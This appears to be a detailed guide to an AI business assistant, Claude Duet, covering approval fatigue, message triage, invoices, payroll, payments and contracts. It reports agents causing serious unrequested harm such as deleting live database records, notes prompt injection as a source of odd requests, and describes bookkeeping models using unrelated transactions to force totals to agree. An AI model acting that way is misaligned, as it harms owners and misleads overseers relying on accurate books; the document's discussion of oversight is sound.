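The human testers did much worse than the classifier. They stopped the dangerous command in 143 sessions, or 13.6%. They stopped about 17% of the commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. The classifier's rate did not change with session length.

This decline is an example of approval fatigue, in which people who receive many requests begin to approve them without reading them. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. *Approval is not oversight* (2026), a blog post by the software vendor Unless, argues from these figures that people come to treat a series of requests as a queue to clear. The vendor recommends that firms decide in advance what an agent may do, have the system enforce those limits, and keep a record of the agent's actions.

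Neely (2026), in *Human oversight wears out the overseer (Marek Kowalkiewicz)*, traces this concern to Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed in 1983 that as automation improves, operators get less practice for the moments when they are needed. Neely still considers approval useful early on, when reading every output teaches people what a system does. Neely suggests fewer approval requests, a short list of actions that always need approval, and a second check by a different system.

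In its reply to this concern, quoted by Pogorelec, Anthropic calls approval fatigue "a serious issue" and says it will keep adjusting how often Duet asks for approval. Duet's design already resembles Neely's suggestions. Duet can send some routine messages without an approval card, it must always ask before a payment, and the action check runs separately from the model. The drawback of asking less often is that the owner sees fewer messages before they go out.

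Owners may do better with Duet than the testers did with Claude Code. The testers worked in an artificial setting with no business of their own to protect, whereas an owner reads a plain-English email to a real customer. Some evidence also suggests that people pay more attention when a request contains a decision worth considering. Claude Code users reject only 3% of permission requests but 39% of the plans that Claude submits for approval. A Duet card showing a complete email may be closer to a plan than to a one-line command.

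But fewer cards would not solve the whole problem. The testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, before fatigue could have had much effect. Some probably did not understand the command or assumed Claude would not propose anything harmful. An owner could make the same assumption about Duet after a few weeks of good drafts.

Data from real use of Claude Code also favours the automated check, though less strongly. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its security systems had flagged, using only accounts that had permitted this. It looked for serious harm that the user had not clearly asked for, such as deleting records from a live database. It found such harm in 6.3% of the sessions in which people approved actions themselves and in 2.4% of those in auto mode. People chose their own mode, so differences in the kind of work they did may explain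 part of the gap.

In the controlled experiment, people stopped only six commands that the classifier had let through. An owner's review of Duet's work should catch more of what a classifier misses, because many small-business errors are not obviously dangerous. A classifier would probably let through a quote that uses last month's price or a reminder to a customer who paid in cash that morning. The owner would recognize both mistakes at once, but only if they read the card.

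### What to read on a card before approving

In its guidance for Claude in Chrome, Anthropic recommends close review of anything that involves money, messages sent in the user's name or important files. Most of Duet's cards will involve at least one of these. An owner should check the following before approving:

- **The reason for the request.** If the owner does not know why Duet wants to do something, they should decline and ask. An unexpected request may be a misunderstanding or the result of a prompt injection.
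- **Every recipient.** Two customers may share a first name, and an address may differ from the right one by a single letter. People who receive a copy count too.
- **Names, amounts and dates.** The card shows what Duet will send or pay, but the figure may come from an outdated record. For a large amount, the owner should open the invoice or contract and compare.
- **Attachments and links.** In Anthropic's sample conversation, the short email to the investor includes a link to a data room with 25 of the company's documents. By approving the email, the owner also shares those documents.
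- **What the owner can undo.** A wrong meeting time is easy to correct, but a signature or a deleted file may not be.

If the owner cannot check a payment within the eight-minute limit, it is safer to choose "Not now" and ask Duet to prepare it again later than to approve the card unread.

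## Missed messages, the morning brief and scheduling

Many of the drafts an owner approves begin with an email or Slack message that Duet found by itself. When Duet finds something important during one of its periodic checks, it either messages the owner immediately or saves the item for the next morning brief.

### From a new message to a draft reply

An invented example, a caterer with Gmail and Slack connected, shows what a check at noon on a Tuesday could involve:

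1. **Reading.** Duet searches both apps for messages that have arrived since the last check. It finds a thank-you note, a supplier's newsletter, an email asking whether 15 more guests can come to Saturday's wedding, and a Slack message from the kitchen about a broken oven.
2. **Sorting.** It decides that the wedding email and the Slack message need a reply.
3. **Drafting.** It looks up the price per guest in the original quote and drafts an answer to the couple.
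4. **Interrupting or waiting.** The caterer has a dinner to cook that evening, so Duet messages them about the oven immediately. The wedding is four days away, so it saves the draft for Wednesday's brief.

Duet can't tell which threads need the owner's attention just from who wrote last. A thank-you note from a customer doesn't need a reply, but a caterer who wrote last to promise a quote by Monday still has to send it. Searching for the owner's name would also miss some relevant threads. Anthropic's sample briefing for Cowork includes a Slack discussion about headcount because it related to the user's own hiring request, even though nobody had tagged the user.

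The information needed for a task is sometimes spread across apps. The Verge tested Duet for a week with a reporter's work email, calendar, Google Docs and Slack. According to TecStudio's *Claude Duet conecta apps de trabalho, mas às vezes erra o tom* (2026), a Brazilian article about the test, Duet connected a meeting summary in the reporter's email with a direct message in Slack, and identified the reporter's boss from a shared document for their weekly meetings.

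Duet can't see what happens outside the connected apps. If the caterer has already phoned the couple, the thread still looks unanswered, and the draft may contradict what they agreed on the phone. The caterer can prevent this by sending Duet a short note after the call.

A draft may also commit the business to something. If Duet writes that 15 more guests are no problem, the caterer will need enough staff to serve them, but the staff rota may be on a kitchen wall, where Duet can't see it. Drafts can also go out of date. If Duet drafts the reply at noon and the couple write at 2 p.m. that only ten more people are coming, the draft is wrong, so it's worth checking the thread for newer messages before approving a reply the next morning.

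### Messages that arrive between checks

If Duet checks for messages every four hours and they arrive evenly over that time, a message waits an average of two hours before Duet sees it. The wait ranges from almost nothing for a message that arrives just before a check to four hours for one that arrives just after. The owner may not look at their phone until later.

For urgent messages, the chance that Duet checks in time matters more than the average. If a customer needs an answer within an hour, a check every four hours has a one in four chance of falling within that hour. Checking every two hours would raise the chance to one in two but use up the subscription's limits faster.

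Delays can be longer in the evening. If the last check of the day is at 6 p.m., an email that arrives at 6:30 may wait until the morning brief. A locksmith or a vet who treats emergencies therefore shouldn't rely on Duet to catch urgent requests. They could put an emergency phone number in their email signature and in an automatic reply.

### The morning brief

The sample brief on Anthropic's product page is for the owner of the café group. It has five items:

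| Item | What Duet has prepared | What the owner has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Interview times for three finalists and the invitations | See them today, because one has another offer that expires at 6 p.m. |
| Northfield contract | A summary of Northfield's changes to a $410,000 renewal | Decide on the changes, including 60 days to pay each invoice |
| Chicago café | The health permit application | Approve the $640 fee |
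| Investor meeting | Slides with third-quarter figures | Check two slides before Thursday at 10 |
| Customers | Refunds for 27 wrong delivery orders | Review the refunds |

The brief saves the owner work as well as reading time, because Duet has already started on each item. It also groups complaints, so the owner can see patterns that would be hard to spot in an inbox. Of the 27 wrong orders, 19 came from Valencia, apparently one of the cafés, so the owner knows where to look for the cause.

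Shortening the messages can remove details the owner needs. If one of the 27 customers had received food containing an allergen, the owner would need to call that customer that morning, but the brief would show the complaint only as part of the total. The Northfield item lists no deadline, so the owner can't tell from the brief whether the contract can wait until after the investor meeting. Before putting off an item, an owner should ask Duet when it is due or open the original message.

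The brief doesn't list what Duet left out, but an owner can ask, "Which messages from customers did you leave out of today's brief?" The answer may include messages that Duet read and left out as unimportant, but it won't include any that Duet never found.

TecStudio reports that in The Verge's test, the morning highlights included a reminder to bring an item for a video shoot before a trip. Duet also put its suggestions on cards, which the reporter could swipe to dismiss or to let Duet start on the task.

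### Changing what Duet watches and when it writes

The owner chooses which apps to connect and can also give Duet instructions in ordinary language, such as "Tell me at once if a customer cancels" or "Leave newsletters out of the brief." Claude Tag accepts similar instructions in Slack. Anthropic's *Claude Tag now reads even more of the room* (2026) gives the example "Never respond here unless someone tags you."

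The owner can check Claude's memory settings to see whether Claude has saved an instruction. Dismissing a card is less clear than an instruction, since the suggestion may have been wrong, too early or about something the owner had already done. If Duet keeps making the same unwanted suggestion, the owner should explain why it's unhelpful.

An owner expecting an important email can ask Duet to look for it now. For more frequent checks, they could set up a scheduled task in the regular Claude app. Tom's Guide's *I built a Claude agent to manage my inbox* describes an hourly task that reviews Gmail messages received since the previous run and drafts replies. The user can choose an interval as short as five minutes.

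The owner can get fewer messages by silencing the Duet app in the phone's notification settings, although this would also silence urgent ones. Claude has had a quiet hours setting since July, but Anthropic introduced it alongside break reminders in the regular app, so it may not affect Duet.

### Scheduling a meeting

Anthropic lists scheduling among the simple administrative tasks that Duet can take on. It still involves several steps, for example when an owner in Denver asks Duet to arrange a half-hour call with Tom, a supplier in Boston:

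1. **Reading the calendar.** Duet looks for free half-hours in the owner's calendar. It usually can't see Tom's.
2. **Proposing times.** It drafts an email offering Wednesday at noon or Thursday at 3 p.m., Boston time.
3. **Reading the answer.** Tom chooses Thursday. Duet finds his reply at its next check and looks at the calendar again, because the owner may have filled that time in the meantime.
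4. **Preparing the invitation.** Duet drafts an invitation with the time, the video link and Tom's address, and the owner approves it.
5. **Handling a change.** If Tom later asks for Friday, Duet has to check that Friday is free and move the existing event. If it creates a second event instead, the owner may turn up for both.

Duet may not see Tom's answers until its next periodic check, so a long exchange can be slow. If Duet checks every four hours, two replies from Tom would add four hours on average and eight at most. A phone call is quicker for arranging a meeting later the same day.

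The hiring item in the sample brief shows how email can help with scheduling. One finalist's other offer expires at 6 p.m., and Duet has arranged all three interviews for that day. But the brief describes the invitations as ready, which suggests that Duet has not sent them, so the owner should check that the finalists have agreed to the times.

### Time zones, tentative holds and missing calendars

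**Time zones.** If Tom writes "3 works for me", he probably means 3 p.m. in Boston, which is 1 p.m. in Denver. Clock changes can also alter the difference between cities. London is normally five hours ahead of New York, but was only four ahead from 25 October to 1 November 2026, because British clocks went back a week before American ones. Proposed times should always include the city or time zone.

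On a Monday, "next Thursday" can mean Thursday of the same week or the following week. Duet should put the calendar date in its reply so that the other person can correct it.

A tentative hold is a calendar entry that keeps a time free for something unconfirmed, such as a site visit. Duet may double-book the owner if it ignores holds, but it may offer too few times if it treats them all as firm appointments, especially when the owner forgets to delete old holds. The owner can tell Duet which holds it may replace.

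Many owners keep family appointments in a separate calendar, and salons and repair shops often take bookings in their own software. If the owner hasn't connected these, Duet will treat a booked afternoon as free and offer it to someone. To prevent this, the owner can connect the second calendar or mark those times as "busy" in the first one.

A plumber with a job from 9 to 11 can't start another at 11 if the next customer lives 40 minutes away. The plumber could tell Duet to leave 45 minutes between jobs at different addresses.

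### Misread threads and misjudged urgency

Duet made both of these mistakes in The Verge's test. Duet pressed the reporter about a story that still needed editing, although it was early and the story had no firm deadline. It also missed that an email had implied the link would follow once the story came out.

A small business could have the same problem with a customer who writes, "I'll send the signed quote when my husband is back." If Duet overlooks the second half of the sentence, it may draft a reminder the next day. The owner should reread the customer's last message before approving a reminder, because the draft may look reasonable on its own.

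TecStudio also describes a better judgement from the same week. Duet noticed that the reporter's upcoming days off would leave little time to finish an important draft. It suggested updating the weekly notes for the editor and prepared a Slack message explaining the change. This required considering the calendar and the state of the draft together, which a busy person could easily fail to do.

The test covered one reporter for one week, and TecStudio gives no count of correct and incorrect suggestions, so the test can't show how often Duet makes these mistakes. A journalist's deadlines also differ from a contractor's appointments.

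Some misjudgements happen because the necessary information is in a colleague's inbox. Reynar (2026), in *What Claude Duet needs to know to judge what's urgent*, argues that urgency within a company depends on facts spread across everyone's email. For example, a customer's polite question about an order may be urgent because a colleague promised delivery that day. Reynar writes for a company that has an interest in this argument because it sells software for pooling such information. The problem is still real for a firm with several employees, but it matters much less to an owner who works alone.

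### What triage errors add up to in a week

Even a low error rate can produce many wrong alerts when few messages are urgent. Suppose a business receives 120 messages a day, 6 of them urgent, and Duet catches 90% of the urgent ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. These figures are hypothetical and don't come from tests of Duet.

In a five-day week, the business receives 600 messages, including 30 urgent ones. Duet catches 27 of the urgent messages and misses 3. It also flags 5% of the 570 non-urgent messages, or about 28, so about half of all its flags are wrong.

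If Duet flagged messages more readily, it would miss fewer urgent ones but interrupt the owner more often. The table compares the example with two other assumed sets of rates for the same 600 messages.

| Urgent messages caught | Other messages wrongly flagged | Urgent messages missed in a week | Wrong flags in a week | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 6 | about 6 | 19% |
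| 90% | 5% | 3 | about 28 | 51% |
| 97% | 10% | about 1 | 57 | 66% |

The best balance depends on how much harm a missed message would do. A wedding caterer might accept 57 unnecessary alerts a week to avoid losing a booking. An owner who spends most of the day up a ladder would find that many alerts a nuisance and might start ignoring them all, including the correct ones.

The share of flags that are wrong also depends on how many messages are urgent. If a business receives 40 messages a day and 10 are urgent, the 90% and 5% rates produce about 7 wrong flags a week and 45 correct ones, so only 14% of the flags are wrong. The alerts are then much easier to trust, even though Duet's error rates are the same.

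### Tests of similar agents

Tests of similar products provide some evidence about Duet, but not the rates needed for this calculation. One concerns Claude Tag, which used to judge each Slack message separately, using a small classifier to decide whether Claude should respond. In Anthropic's example, two engineers are working on the same bug, and one has a theory while the other has the evidence. Neither message asks for help, so the classifier did nothing, even though the two messages together show a task that Claude could take on.

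In August 2026, Anthropic removed the classifier and let Claude consider the whole channel, its memory and its standing instructions. Anthropic says this made Claude roughly 30% better at deciding whether to respond. It doesn't explain how it measured the improvement or how accurate Claude was before, so the figure can't be converted into an error rate. The improvement does suggest that Duet will judge a message better with access to related conversations.

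The venture capital firm a16z asked three AI email assistants, Fyxer, Serif and Jace, to write an email scheduling a dinner for the following Thursday, and all three did. Serif can exchange emails with the other person and send the invitation, while Fyxer creates a link where the other person picks a time. One simple request doesn't show how they would handle a conflict or a change of plan, where most scheduling mistakes are likely to happen.

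In January, a journalist at Tech Brew (2026) used Cowork to clear an inbox and found it helpful but cumbersome, because nearly every step required permission. The journalist thought it could be worth $20 a month, but not $100. Duet reads and drafts without asking, so it should be less tiring for this work.

### Auditing a week of triage

An owner can measure Duet's errors in their own inbox. A week is long enough to find common problems, and checking 600 messages at six seconds each takes about an hour.

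1. **Define "urgent" before the week begins.** One possible definition is a message that would cost the business money or a customer if it waited until the next morning.
2. **Leave the apps connected and the instructions unchanged.** Otherwise the owner won't know which version of the setup caused an error.
3. **Mark the urgent messages at the end of the week.** The owner should go through email and Slack without looking at Duet's alerts, which could influence their judgement. The spam folder and archived messages count too.
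4. **Compare the two lists.** The owner counts the urgent messages that Duet flagged in time, flagged too late or missed, and the alerts that weren't urgent.
5. **Check the drafts and invitations.** For each one, the owner notes any wrong fact, unintended promise, date or recipient.

The remedy for a late alert or missed message depends on the cause. If Duet flagged a message as urgent but read it too late, the owner needs more frequent checks or a phone number for emergencies. If Duet read the message in time but classified it as unimportant, a clearer instruction may help. If the message was in an app that Duet can't read, the owner has to connect the app or keep checking it personally.

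Reading only a sample of the messages that Duet didn't flag saves time, but it works badly when misses are rare. In the example above, 3 of the roughly 545 unflagged messages are urgent. A random sample of 100 would include none of those 3 more than half the time. Reading all the subject lines and opening the doubtful messages is more reliable.

A week without a missed message is encouraging but doesn't prove much. If Duet catches all 30 urgent messages that week, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 10%, by a standard rule of thumb that divides three by the number of cases. After four weeks with no misses in 120 urgent messages, the upper limit falls to about 2.5%. Until then, the owner should keep looking through the inbox once a day.

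## Unpaid invoices, payroll and payments

To find unpaid invoices, Duet has to compare the firm's accounting records with the payments that have come in. It can't find them by searching the inbox, because a customer who forgets to pay usually sends no message.

Late payment is a common problem for small firms. The UK government estimated in 2025 that it costs the British economy about £11 billion a year and closes 38 businesses a day. In the United States, the payroll company Paychex cites a Bluevine survey in which late payment affected about 59% of small and medium-sized businesses. About 17% had missed or nearly missed a payroll because of it, and nearly three in ten owners had delayed their own pay. Bluevine lends to firms that are short of cash, so it has an interest in drawing attention to the problem.

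### Finding the invoices that need a reminder

Anthropic's *Using Claude for your small business* describes how Claude chases invoices in Cowork with the Small Business plugin, a package of ready-made workflows. With QuickBooks, Stripe and Gmail connected, Duet would need to take similar steps:

1. Read the open invoices in QuickBooks.
2. Look in Stripe for payments that QuickBooks doesn't show against an invoice.
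3. Search Gmail for complaints, promises to pay and agreed extensions.
4. Sort the remaining invoices by days overdue.
5. Draft a reminder for each one.
6. Send the reminders that the owner approves.

The connectors have functions for all the work in QuickBooks and Stripe. According to *Intuit QuickBooks*, Anthropic's catalogue entry for the connector, Claude can retrieve invoices, search for a customer and produce a receivables ageing report, which groups unpaid invoices by how late they are. Intuit's *QuickBooks Expands Connector in Claude and Plugin in ChatGPT* adds that Claude can send reminders for overdue invoices and download an invoice as a PDF.

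Stripe processes card payments, and its *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* lists charges, refunds, invoices and the payments made on each invoice among the records an agent can read. Claude reads all of them through one general function and makes changes through another, which can void an invoice, cancel a subscription or delete a coupon. Stripe requires a person to confirm a refund, but its documentation doesn't mark these other changes as needing confirmation. Chasing invoices only requires reading, so an owner who uses Stripe for nothing else in Duet can block the function that makes changes.

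An owner who signs in to Stripe from Claude also has to reauthorize the connection every 14 days, however often Claude uses it. If the owner doesn't notice that it has expired, Duet will still see open invoices in QuickBooks but not new payments in Stripe, and it may draft reminders to customers who have paid. A calendar entry every two weeks would prevent this.

### An example with $12,000 open

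Suppose a sign maker has five open invoices in QuickBooks, worth $12,000 in total. All but the first are past their due dates.

| Amount | Situation | App that shows it | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4,000 | Not yet due | QuickBooks | Wait |
| $3,000 | 12 days late | QuickBooks | Send a friendly reminder |
| $2,500 | 40 days late | QuickBooks | Send a firmer reminder or phone |
| $1,500 | Paid by card, but still open in QuickBooks | Stripe | Match the payment to the invoice |
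| $1,000 | The customer says the sign has the wrong phone number | Gmail | Answer the complaint |

Only the second and third invoices, together worth $5,500, call for a reminder. With QuickBooks alone, Duet would find $8,000 overdue and draft four reminders, two of them to customers who shouldn't receive one. Connecting Stripe would reduce the total to $6,500, and then connecting Gmail would reduce it to $5,500.

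A reminder about the $1,500 would annoy a customer who has already paid. A reminder about the $1,000 could do more damage, because it would suggest that nobody read the complaint.

Stripe's list of disputes shows card payments that customers have challenged through their bank. The customer with the faulty sign hasn't paid, so the problem appears only in the email thread. If the customer had complained by phone, none of the three apps would show it. The owner could note the call on the invoice in QuickBooks or tell Duet about it.

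Email can also change what to do about the other invoices. If the customer who is 12 days late has written "Paying Friday", the reminder can wait until the following Monday.

### Matching payments to invoices

The $1,500 invoice may still be open in QuickBooks because the bank deposit doesn't match it. The customer paid $1,500 by card, but Stripe deducted its fee before sending the money to the bank. If the fee was $44, the bank received $1,456, and no invoice has that amount. Stripe may also have combined several customers' payments into one deposit. Duet should therefore compare the invoice with the original charge in Stripe, which shows the full amount and usually the customer's name.

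The Cowork workflow matches records by amount and date. This works well for unusual amounts, but if a customer pays $1,500 every month, a payment on 3 November could be for October's invoice or November's. An invoice number in the payment description would show which. Otherwise the owner should ask the customer or apply a fixed rule, such as paying off the oldest invoice first.

An unmatched payment can also make the accounts wrong. A bookkeeper might enter the deposit as a new sale while the invoice is still open. If the firm counts income when it issues an invoice, the $1,500 now appears as income twice. Profit looks $1,500 too high, and the customer still seems to owe money.

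Intuit describes the connector's sales functions in detail but doesn't mention recording a payment against an invoice. Duet may therefore be able to find the match but not enter it, and the owner would then have to enter it in QuickBooks. Doing so reduces the total of open invoices to $10,500.

Stripe shows only payments made through Stripe. A bank transfer will usually appear first in the firm's bank account, and a paper cheque may still be in the post or waiting to be deposited. A firm that takes many payments by transfer or cheque should bring QuickBooks up to date before asking Duet for reminders.

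### Writing and sending the reminders

In Cowork, Claude drafts each reminder based on the customer's payment history. A customer who normally pays on time gets a friendly message, and a repeat late payer gets a firmer one. The owner can correct the rules, for example by telling Claude to start chasing at 15 days, and Claude saves the change for next time.

A reminder for the $3,000 invoice needs only a few facts: "Invoice 1042 for $3,000 was due on 12 November. Could you let me know when you expect to pay?" The customer who is 40 days late may need a phone call instead, especially if they haven't answered earlier reminders.

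Claude can send reminders through QuickBooks, and Anthropic says the connector always shows a preview and asks for confirmation first. Before confirming, the owner should check whether the customer has paid since Duet wrote the draft.

Duet won't include the firm's full bank account number in a reminder, so the customer needs another way to find out how to pay. The QuickBooks connector can create a payment link, but only if the firm has an approved QuickBooks Payments account. A firm that takes bank transfers can refer the customer to the bank details on the original invoice.

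QuickBooks can send its own automatic reminders. An owner who has turned these on should turn them off before using Duet for the same invoices, or a customer could receive two reminders on the same day.

Customers may also reply with a question or ask to pay in instalments. Duet can draft an answer, but the owner should decide whether to extend credit by accepting, for example, $500 a month for five months on the $2,500 invoice.

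### Tests of AI bookkeeping

Chasing invoices uses only a small part of the books. AccountingBench, which the accounting software company Penrose published in July 2025, tested a much longer task. Penrose gave AI models a year of financial records from a real software company and asked them to close the books for each month. The models had to categorize each transaction correctly and make the accounts agree with the bank and payment records. Penrose compared the results with an accountant's.

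The best models, Claude 4 and Grok 4, stayed within about 5% of the accountant's figures in the early months. By the end of the year they were more than 15% off, because they had carried earlier mistakes forward. When totals didn't agree, some models used unrelated transactions to make up the difference instead of finding the cause.

These scores are now mainly of historical interest because Claude Opus 5.5, the model behind Duet, came out 14 months after the 2025 test and may do far better. The way the errors grew is still a reason to check each month's books before starting the next. An agent that puts 98% of a business's 200 monthly transactions in the right category makes 4 mistakes a month, which add up to 48 by the end of the year if nobody corrects them. A wrong opening balance can also affect every month after it.

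An owner can run a similar test on a month their accountant has already closed by giving Claude the original bank and Stripe records without the accountant's categories, asking it to sort the transactions, and comparing its categories with the accountant's. The size of the mistakes matters as well as their number. Filing a $12 parking receipt under travel instead of vehicle costs makes little difference, but treating a $20,000 loan as income would badly distort the profit.

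In the Cowork workflow for closing the month, Claude produces a one-page summary and a spreadsheet of matched and flagged transactions. The owner and accountant then decide what to change in the books.

### Payroll through Gusto

Gusto is an American payroll service that calculates wages and taxes and pays employees. Bramwell (2026) reported in *Gusto Brings Payroll Into Claude and Slack* that on 8 April Gusto made it possible to run payroll inside Claude. The feature is open only to "eligible customers", so an owner should check whether their account qualifies before relying on it.

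Anthropic's catalogue entry for the Gusto connector lists functions for looking up employees and their pay, recording hours, and listing and running payrolls. It lists none specifically for bonuses or reimbursements, so the owner may have to add these in Gusto.

Suppose a shop employee, Ana, earns $20 an hour and is paid every two weeks. She worked 44 hours in the first week and 36 in the second. The owner has promised her a $200 holiday bonus and owes her $60 for cleaning supplies she bought for the shop.

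| Item | Calculation | Amount | Taxed as wages? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular hours | 76 × $20 | $1,520 | Yes |
| Overtime | 4 × $30 | $120 | Yes |
| Holiday bonus | | $200 | Yes |
| Cleaning supplies | Receipt for $60 | $60 | No |
| Total before deductions | | $1,900 | $1,840 of it |

Duet could get the hours from a spreadsheet or a Slack message, but it needs the hours for each week, not just the 80-hour total. US federal law generally requires overtime pay for hours over 40 in a week, and an employer can't average the two weeks. If Duet recorded 80 regular hours, Ana would receive $40 too little.

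Duet could also mistakenly record the $60 as a bonus. Ana would then pay tax on money she had spent for the shop, and the shop would owe another $4.59 in Social Security and Medicare taxes, at the employer's rate of 7.65%.

Gusto calculates taxes and deductions from these entries, but it can't detect when someone has entered the wrong hours. On its connector page, Gusto promises to ask the owner to confirm every change "before anything moves". Cosgrove explains in *Gusto Now Works Where You Do* that Gusto combines the conversation with its own screens for sensitive actions such as running payroll. Because app screens may not appear in Duet, an owner might have to open Gusto or the regular Claude app for the final step.

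Before confirming, the owner should compare the payroll with the previous one. If the total has risen from $8,000 to $9,400, the owner should be able to explain the extra $1,400 through overtime, bonuses or a new employee. The owner should also check whether any former employees are still listed or new ones are missing. Changes in pay are easy to overlook when the owner agreed to them in conversation and never entered them in Gusto.

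Bank payments to employees can take several working days, so an owner who leaves an approval request unanswered over a weekend may pay everyone late. Asking Duet to prepare the payroll at least a day before Gusto's deadline leaves time to correct any mistakes.

Firms that use QuickBooks for payroll can do less through Claude. They can look up payslips, benefits and time-off rules, and ask whether the company is ready to run payroll. Anthropic says Claude can also enter a new employee or set base pay. But Intuit lists running payroll as an upcoming feature, so for now the owner has to do it in QuickBooks.

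### Privacy of payroll data

The Gusto connector can also retrieve employees' home addresses and earnings. Cosgrove says owners can control which types of data Claude can access, and can leave switched off anything Duet doesn't need for payroll.

Anthropic's small-business tutorial says the company doesn't train Claude on a customer's business data. Gusto's help page distinguishes between types of account. Anthropic's commercial terms rule out training on customers' inputs and outputs, but people with consumer accounts have to opt out. Duet runs on individual plans, so an owner should check the "Help improve Claude" setting, under Privacy in Claude's settings, before connecting Gusto.

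### Payroll and the ban on transfers

Duet refuses to move money between bank accounts, even with approval. That may not prevent it from running payroll, in which Gusto collects money from the firm's account and pays the employees. Pogorelec doesn't mention payroll when she describes the rules, but it resembles a payment more than a transfer between the owner's accounts, and Duet can make payments with approval each time.

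The ban does matter when the payroll account is short of money. Suppose payroll will cost $9,400 including taxes, and the firm has $7,000 in checking and $10,000 in savings. Duet can point out that checking is $2,400 short, but the owner has to move the money in the bank's own app and wait for it to arrive before approving the payroll.

Stripe's documentation describes functions for sending money from a Stripe account and transferring it between Stripe balances, both with human confirmation. Anthropic's catalogue entry for the connector, *Stripe*, lists neither, so Duet probably can't use Stripe to get around the ban.

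A firm can also prevent a shortage by collecting unpaid invoices before payday. Anthropic's *Small Business*, the catalogue entry for the plugin, describes a payroll workflow that checks whether the firm will have enough cash, chases overdue invoices and prepares the payroll for the owner to submit. The sign maker above has two invoices that deserve reminders, worth $5,500 in total. But a customer who is already 40 days late may not pay by Friday, so the owner shouldn't count on the full amount.

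### How Duet pays through Link

For purchases, Duet can use Link, Stripe's payment service. Link has a wallet for agents, which gives an agent a way to pay for one purchase without revealing the owner's card number. In Stripe's *Enable agents to spend*, a purchase involves these steps:

1. The agent reaches the seller's checkout and finds out which kinds of payment it accepts.
2. It sends Link a spend request that states the price, names the seller and describes what it wants to buy.
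3. The owner approves or declines the request in Link.
4. If the owner approves, Link issues a virtual card, which is a card number that works for one purchase.
5. The agent enters the number at the checkout and pays.

Some sellers accept a digital token from Link instead of a card number. The owner's approval works in the same way.

The description must be at least 100 characters because the owner relies on it when deciding. It should name the item and seller and explain why the agent is buying it. A request for "office supplies, $310" would be too vague because it doesn't show whether Duet has ordered 10 boxes of paper or 100.

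Link requires a passkey or a face or fingerprint scan for each approval and doesn't accept a password, so an employee who knows the owner's password can't use it to approve a purchase. Link's *Give your agent a wallet you control* also describes an option to approve a budget for an agent to spend. Duet asks before every payment, so owners probably can't use this option with it.

Link sets a spending limit that depends on the user's purchases and on the agent. The limit resets daily, and users can't raise it. An owner who places large orders may need to pay some suppliers directly.

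### The $640 health permit

In Anthropic's demonstration, the card for the café owner's permit fee changes to "Paid" once the owner approves the payment in Link. The demonstration doesn't show the steps in between. If the county's website has an ordinary card form, Link would issue a virtual card for $640, and Duet would enter its number on the form. The county would receive the fee without the owner's real card details.

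Some government websites add a fee for paying by card. If the county charged 2.5%, the total would be $656, more than the owner had approved. Duet would have to change the request to $656 and ask the owner again before Link would authorize it, so an unexpected fee couldn't go through unnoticed.

Sources differ on how long an owner has to approve a payment. Stripe gives 30 minutes, while a single Link help page gives both 30 and 10. The card in the demonstration reads "Expires in 8 min", which may be the time left rather than the full limit. If the request expires, Link doesn't charge anything, and the owner can ask Duet to send a new one.

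Approval in Link doesn't prove that the county has received the money. The website could fail after the owner approves the request, or it could block Duet's browser. The owner should look for a receipt from the county and check the payment in Link's activity list. If there is no receipt but the request is still active, Link advises contacting its support team before approving another request for the same purchase. A second approval could make the owner pay the $640 twice.

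The payment also has to go into the books. It may appear on the card statement as "LINK*" followed by the seller's name, which a bookkeeper might not recognize. Saving the county's receipt in the same folder as the permit makes the payment easier to match later.

### When Duet buys the wrong thing

Link holds its users responsible for everything their agents buy, even if an agent accidentally chooses a different product. When the owner approves a request, they agree to the amount, but this doesn't guarantee that the right item is in the basket. For an expensive order, the owner should ask Duet for the exact product name, size and quantity before approving it.

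After a purchase, the seller handles missing or damaged goods, and Link handles duplicate charges and amounts above the approved limit. If the agent chose the wrong product, Link refers the user to the company behind the agent, which for Duet is Anthropic, but returning the item to the seller may be quicker.

The seller may send a refund to the virtual card instead of the owner's real one, in which case Link has to pass the money on. The owner should keep the seller's confirmation, with the date, amount and reference number, until the refund arrives.

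### Shop Pay

Shop Pay is the checkout service of Shopify, whose software runs many online shops. Shopify's *Using Shop with personal AI agents* explains how an agent can use it. By default, the agent fills a basket and enters the buyer's name and address, then the buyer opens a link to pay. Users can also let an agent pay without asking, within a weekly, monthly or total budget.

Shopify names OpenClaw and Hermes as examples of such agents but doesn't mention Duet. Shopify limits the service to personal use and doesn't allow background processes to use account data unless the account holder is actively directing the agent on their own device. These conditions seem a poor fit for a business whose agent works on a remote machine. An owner could ask Duet to find products in a Shopify store and then complete the purchase themselves.

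## Contracts, marketing, hiring and online shops

Duet can also prepare documents and web pages for customers, job applicants and the public. Mistakes in these can be hard to correct once other people have relied on them. Digital Matters' *What Is Claude Duet?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's product page lists getting contracts ready to send as one of Duet's tasks, though Duet can only do what each connector's functions allow.

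| App | What Duet needs | What it prepares | What the owner checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DocuSign | A template and the agreed terms | An agreement to sign | Names, prices, dates and obligations |
| Canva | Product facts, photos and a design template | Social media posts | Every claim, price and date |
| HubSpot | The history of a contact and a deal | A follow-up email | The recipient and the latest contact |
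| LinkedIn | The duties, pay and place of work | The text of a job post | The requirements and the wording |
| Shopify | Product details, prices and shipping rules | Product pages and a shop design | The shop as a customer would see it |

### Agreements in DocuSign

DocuSign is a service for sending and signing documents electronically. Firms often keep a standard agreement there as a template, with blanks for the details that change.

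Suppose Priya runs an office-cleaning firm and has agreed by email to clean Birch Dental's practice for $1,200 a month, for one year from 4 January 2027. Preparing the contract would involve these steps:

1. Duet finds the client's legal name, the price and the dates in the emails.
2. It chooses the cleaning template and fills in the blanks.
3. It adds the two signers, Priya and the dentist who owns the practice.
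4. Priya reads the agreement and approves sending it.
5. The dentist signs, and then Priya signs.

DocuSign (2026) announced in February that businesses could create, review, send and manage agreements from Cowork. That was eight months before Duet, but connected apps carry over, so Duet should have similar functions.

Connectors from other companies offer more specific functions. Workato's *Docusign MCP server* can show who hasn't signed yet, and Boomi's *DocuSign MCP connector* can correct or cancel an agreement before everyone has signed. Claude's own connector may not have these functions, so Priya might have to make the correction in DocuSign.

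Duet has to ask before it signs anything, so it might offer to sign for Priya once she approves. She should sign in DocuSign herself, because a long contract is hard to read on an approval card. Signing last also lets her see anything the dentist has typed into the form.

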